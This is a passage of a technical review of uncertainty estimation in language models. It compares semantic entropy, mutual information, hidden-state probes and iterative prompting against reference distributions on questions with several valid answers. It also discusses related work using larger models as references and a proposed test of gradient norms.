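The output-based and ensemble estimates lost most of their predictive power when questions had several valid answers. Mutual information had the most consistent results on TriviaQA but fell to chance on MAQA*. Iterative prompting is meant to handle several valid answers, but it did little better than semantic entropy. This is evidence against its assumption that adding an answer to the prompt does not affect the output of a model that has learned the valid answers.

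Tomov and colleagues write that no estimate significantly outperforms a random baseline, which is too strong. With 2,553 questions, a random estimator would rarely score more than 0.02 away from 0.5, so a concordance of 0.66 on AmbigQA* is clearly better than chance. They attribute the higher scores on AmbigQA* largely to its many questions whose reference distribution has almost no entropy.

How much a model knows also affects the results. On MAQA*, the concordance of semantic entropy falls from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter version, while on TriviaQA it rises from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often doesn't know the valid answers and guesses, so its entropy and divergence are both high. A larger model's entropy more often reflects the variety of valid answers. Semantic entropy may therefore become less useful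 on questions with several valid answers as models improve.

The probes' scores fell less than those of the other estimators, although they also started lower. On the base version of Qwen, the linear probe scored 0.65 on both TriviaQA and MAQA*. On MAQA*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, even though it trained on only about 312 questions at a time, which is very few for hidden states with thousands of entries. This result counts against Tomov and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states contain no signal beyond the model's output distribution. A shortage of examples cannot explain the weak results on AmbigQA*, because the probes had more training questions there than on TriviaQA.

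### The theoretical explanation

When a question has one correct answer y*, KL(p*‖p) reduces to −ln p(y*). High entropy then guarantees a high divergence, because a spread-out prediction cannot give much probability to any answer, including the correct one. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.611 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.7, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats.

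Low entropy offers no such guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. A low average loss limits how often this can happen. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats, and 60% of the predictions assign one answer a probability of at least 0.9. Each confident error has a loss of at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, so such errors can make up at most 13% of all predictions, or 22% of the confident ones.

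Both arguments fail if p* can be any distribution. When a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the divergence is zero if the reference does the same and 0.693 nats if it puts all its probability on one of them. In general, for any prediction over K answers, one possible reference gives a divergence of zero and another gives at least ln K. The true reference cannot be determined from the prediction alone.

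This proves less than Tomov and colleagues suggest, because it concerns the worst case for a single prediction. Even when a question has only one correct answer, a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 could have a divergence of either 0.01 or 4.61 nats, depending on which answer is correct. An estimator can still rank questions well on average if the bad cases are rare, as semantic entropy does to some extent with the smallest Gemma model.

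The proof also doesn't cover estimators that use information about the question or the content of the answers. Lyon and Lille can both be correct answers when the question asks for a French city, but 1932 and 1933 can't both be the year a bridge opened. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for ignoring such logical relations and therefore confusing diversity with uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines uncertainty scores with a signal of whether a question is ambiguous, and reports an AUROC of up to 0.904 for predicting errors on TriviaQA. The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels.

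Tomov and colleagues give the example of an ensemble whose models are each certain of a different answer when the true distribution is uniform. Mutual information is then at its maximum, although the averaged prediction matches the truth. A Bayesian could reply that this ensemble is a poor posterior, since none of its members is close to the true distribution. If the truth is instead equally likely to be any member's prediction, mutual information equals the expected value of KL(p*‖p̄), because both are the average divergence of the members from their mean. With two models that are certain of different answers, both are 0.693 nats. The example therefore shows that mutual information fails when the ensemble is badly chosen, but not that the measure itself is flawed.

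The ensemble in the experiment may well be badly chosen in this sense, because it has only three members, which different companies trained on different data. Its concordance of about 0.5 on MAQA* is evidence against treating a few unrelated models as a posterior. It is weaker evidence about adapters or noisy copies of one model, which Tomov and colleagues did not test.

### What the reference counts as missing knowledge

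A model can diverge widely from the reference even when it knows all the relevant facts. Suppose a model knows all three components of the fire triangle but always answers "oxygen". Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer that does not appear among the samples, which gives this model a divergence of about 2.2 nats. With 0.001 instead, it would be about 3.9 nats. The divergence therefore measures whether a model reproduces the frequencies in the text, and its size depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

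This matters most for the instruct models, whose entropy was zero on most questions even when several answers were valid. Part of their measured epistemic uncertainty probably comes from a tendency to repeat one answer. The base models are a fairer test, and semantic entropy was weak for them too, scoring 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA*.

Errors in the counts could also explain part of the fall in scores. The reference for TriviaQA comes from an answer key, while the references for MAQA* come from an average of about 115 passages per question. Random errors in a reference move even a perfect estimator's concordance towards 0.5. Tomov and colleagues recalculated the divergences to allow for uncertainty in the counts. With the most uncertainty, the concordance of semantic entropy for Gemma on MAQA* fell from 0.55 to 0.50. They take this as support for their findings, but it equally shows that the scores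 depend on how exact the reference is. The other two text collections, which gave 0.55 and 0.53, support the findings better.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is open to dispute on AmbigQA*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count ambiguity as epistemic if a clarification would remove it. They criticise Hou and colleagues for calling such uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. This objection largely does not apply to MAQA*, because no clearer wording of the fire triangle question would single out one component.

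### A larger model as the reference

The earlier paper *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger language model in place of the true distribution and examined individual tokens in ordinary text. A small model can be uncertain about what follows both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is", but for different reasons, because the first has essentially one correct continuation and the second has many.

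One test ran a small and a large model on the same text and selected tokens on which the small one was uncertain. It labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident, and "aleatoric-like" if the large model was uncertain too. One pair was the LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters. Their text included Wikipedia articles written after their training ended, which they could not have memorised.

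The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. Because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, a probe could do well by recovering the small model's entropy. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on tokens within narrow bands of the small model's entropy, such as between 2 and 3. They also balanced the two classes and made each preceding token equally common in both.

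Linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 across pairs of models and datasets. Probes trained on Wikipedia still exceeded 0.8 on code, which suggests that they had learned more than patterns specific to one type of text. But this was the easiest version of the task, because the researchers kept only cases where the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same band as the small model's.

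These results look much better than the probes' results on MAQA*, but the tasks differ. Here a probe can succeed by detecting whether a position requires one particular token, such as a date or a name, or allows many. Every question in MAQA* allows several answers, so detecting this would not help to rank the questions. Hidden states may therefore be more useful for identifying which kind of uncertainty a model has than for estimating how much of it is epistemic.

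Ahdritz and colleagues also propose the in-context learning test, which requires no labels. The small model generates several candidates for the next token. For each candidate, the user builds a new prompt from the original text, the candidate and the original text again, with separators between the copies. The score is the lowest next-token entropy across these prompts.

Like iterative prompting, this test is based on the idea that a model repeats an earlier answer if it lacks knowledge, so a low score suggests epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the test's accuracy as non-trivial, but it too can fail if the model generally tends to copy from its prompt.

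Treating a larger model as the truth can mislabel missing knowledge as aleatoric-like uncertainty, a weakness Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if neither model can predict when a bridge opened, both are uncertain and the token gets this label, although one document giving the date would resolve the uncertainty. Models in the same family share training data, so they probably share many such gaps. The method also omits tokens on which the small model is confidently wrong, and it counts different wordings of one answer as different outcomes.

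Later work uses references that do not depend on a larger model's knowledge. MAQA* and AmbigQA*, for example, use text counts. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) evaluates a new method, Credal CBM, on both datasets. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses exact ground-truth uncertainty.

Tomov and colleagues point to other researchers' methods for training a model on joint distributions, which can mean predicting several answers to the same question together. If the answers in each training example are independent draws from p*, such training could give a model the behaviour that iterative prompting assumes it already has.

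### The missing test of gradient norms

Nobody appears to have compared the squared gradient norm with a reference distribution in a language model. Grünefeld and colleagues cite the near-random results of Tomov and colleagues when criticising mutual information, but they did not test their own score on language models in this way. The SemGrad paper reports an advantage on questions with several valid answers, but that result does not come from a comparison with a reference distribution.

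MAQA* would make such a test possible. Because the gradient norm estimates the variance of one answer's probability, squared error is a more natural basis for comparison than KL divergence. If an answer has probability p* in the reference and p under the model, the expected squared error of the model's prediction is

p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p)².

The first term is aleatoric, and the second is the counterpart of epistemic uncertainty. In the diabetes example, the first model gives metformin a probability of 0.6, as the reference does, so the second term is zero. But in logistic regression, the squared gradient norm at p = 0.6 is 92% of its maximum for a given input, so the isotropic score would be misleadingly high unless the gradients of earlier layers corrected for it. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to check whether the gradient norm predicts (p* − p)² better than p(1 − p)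 does, using answers of similar length.
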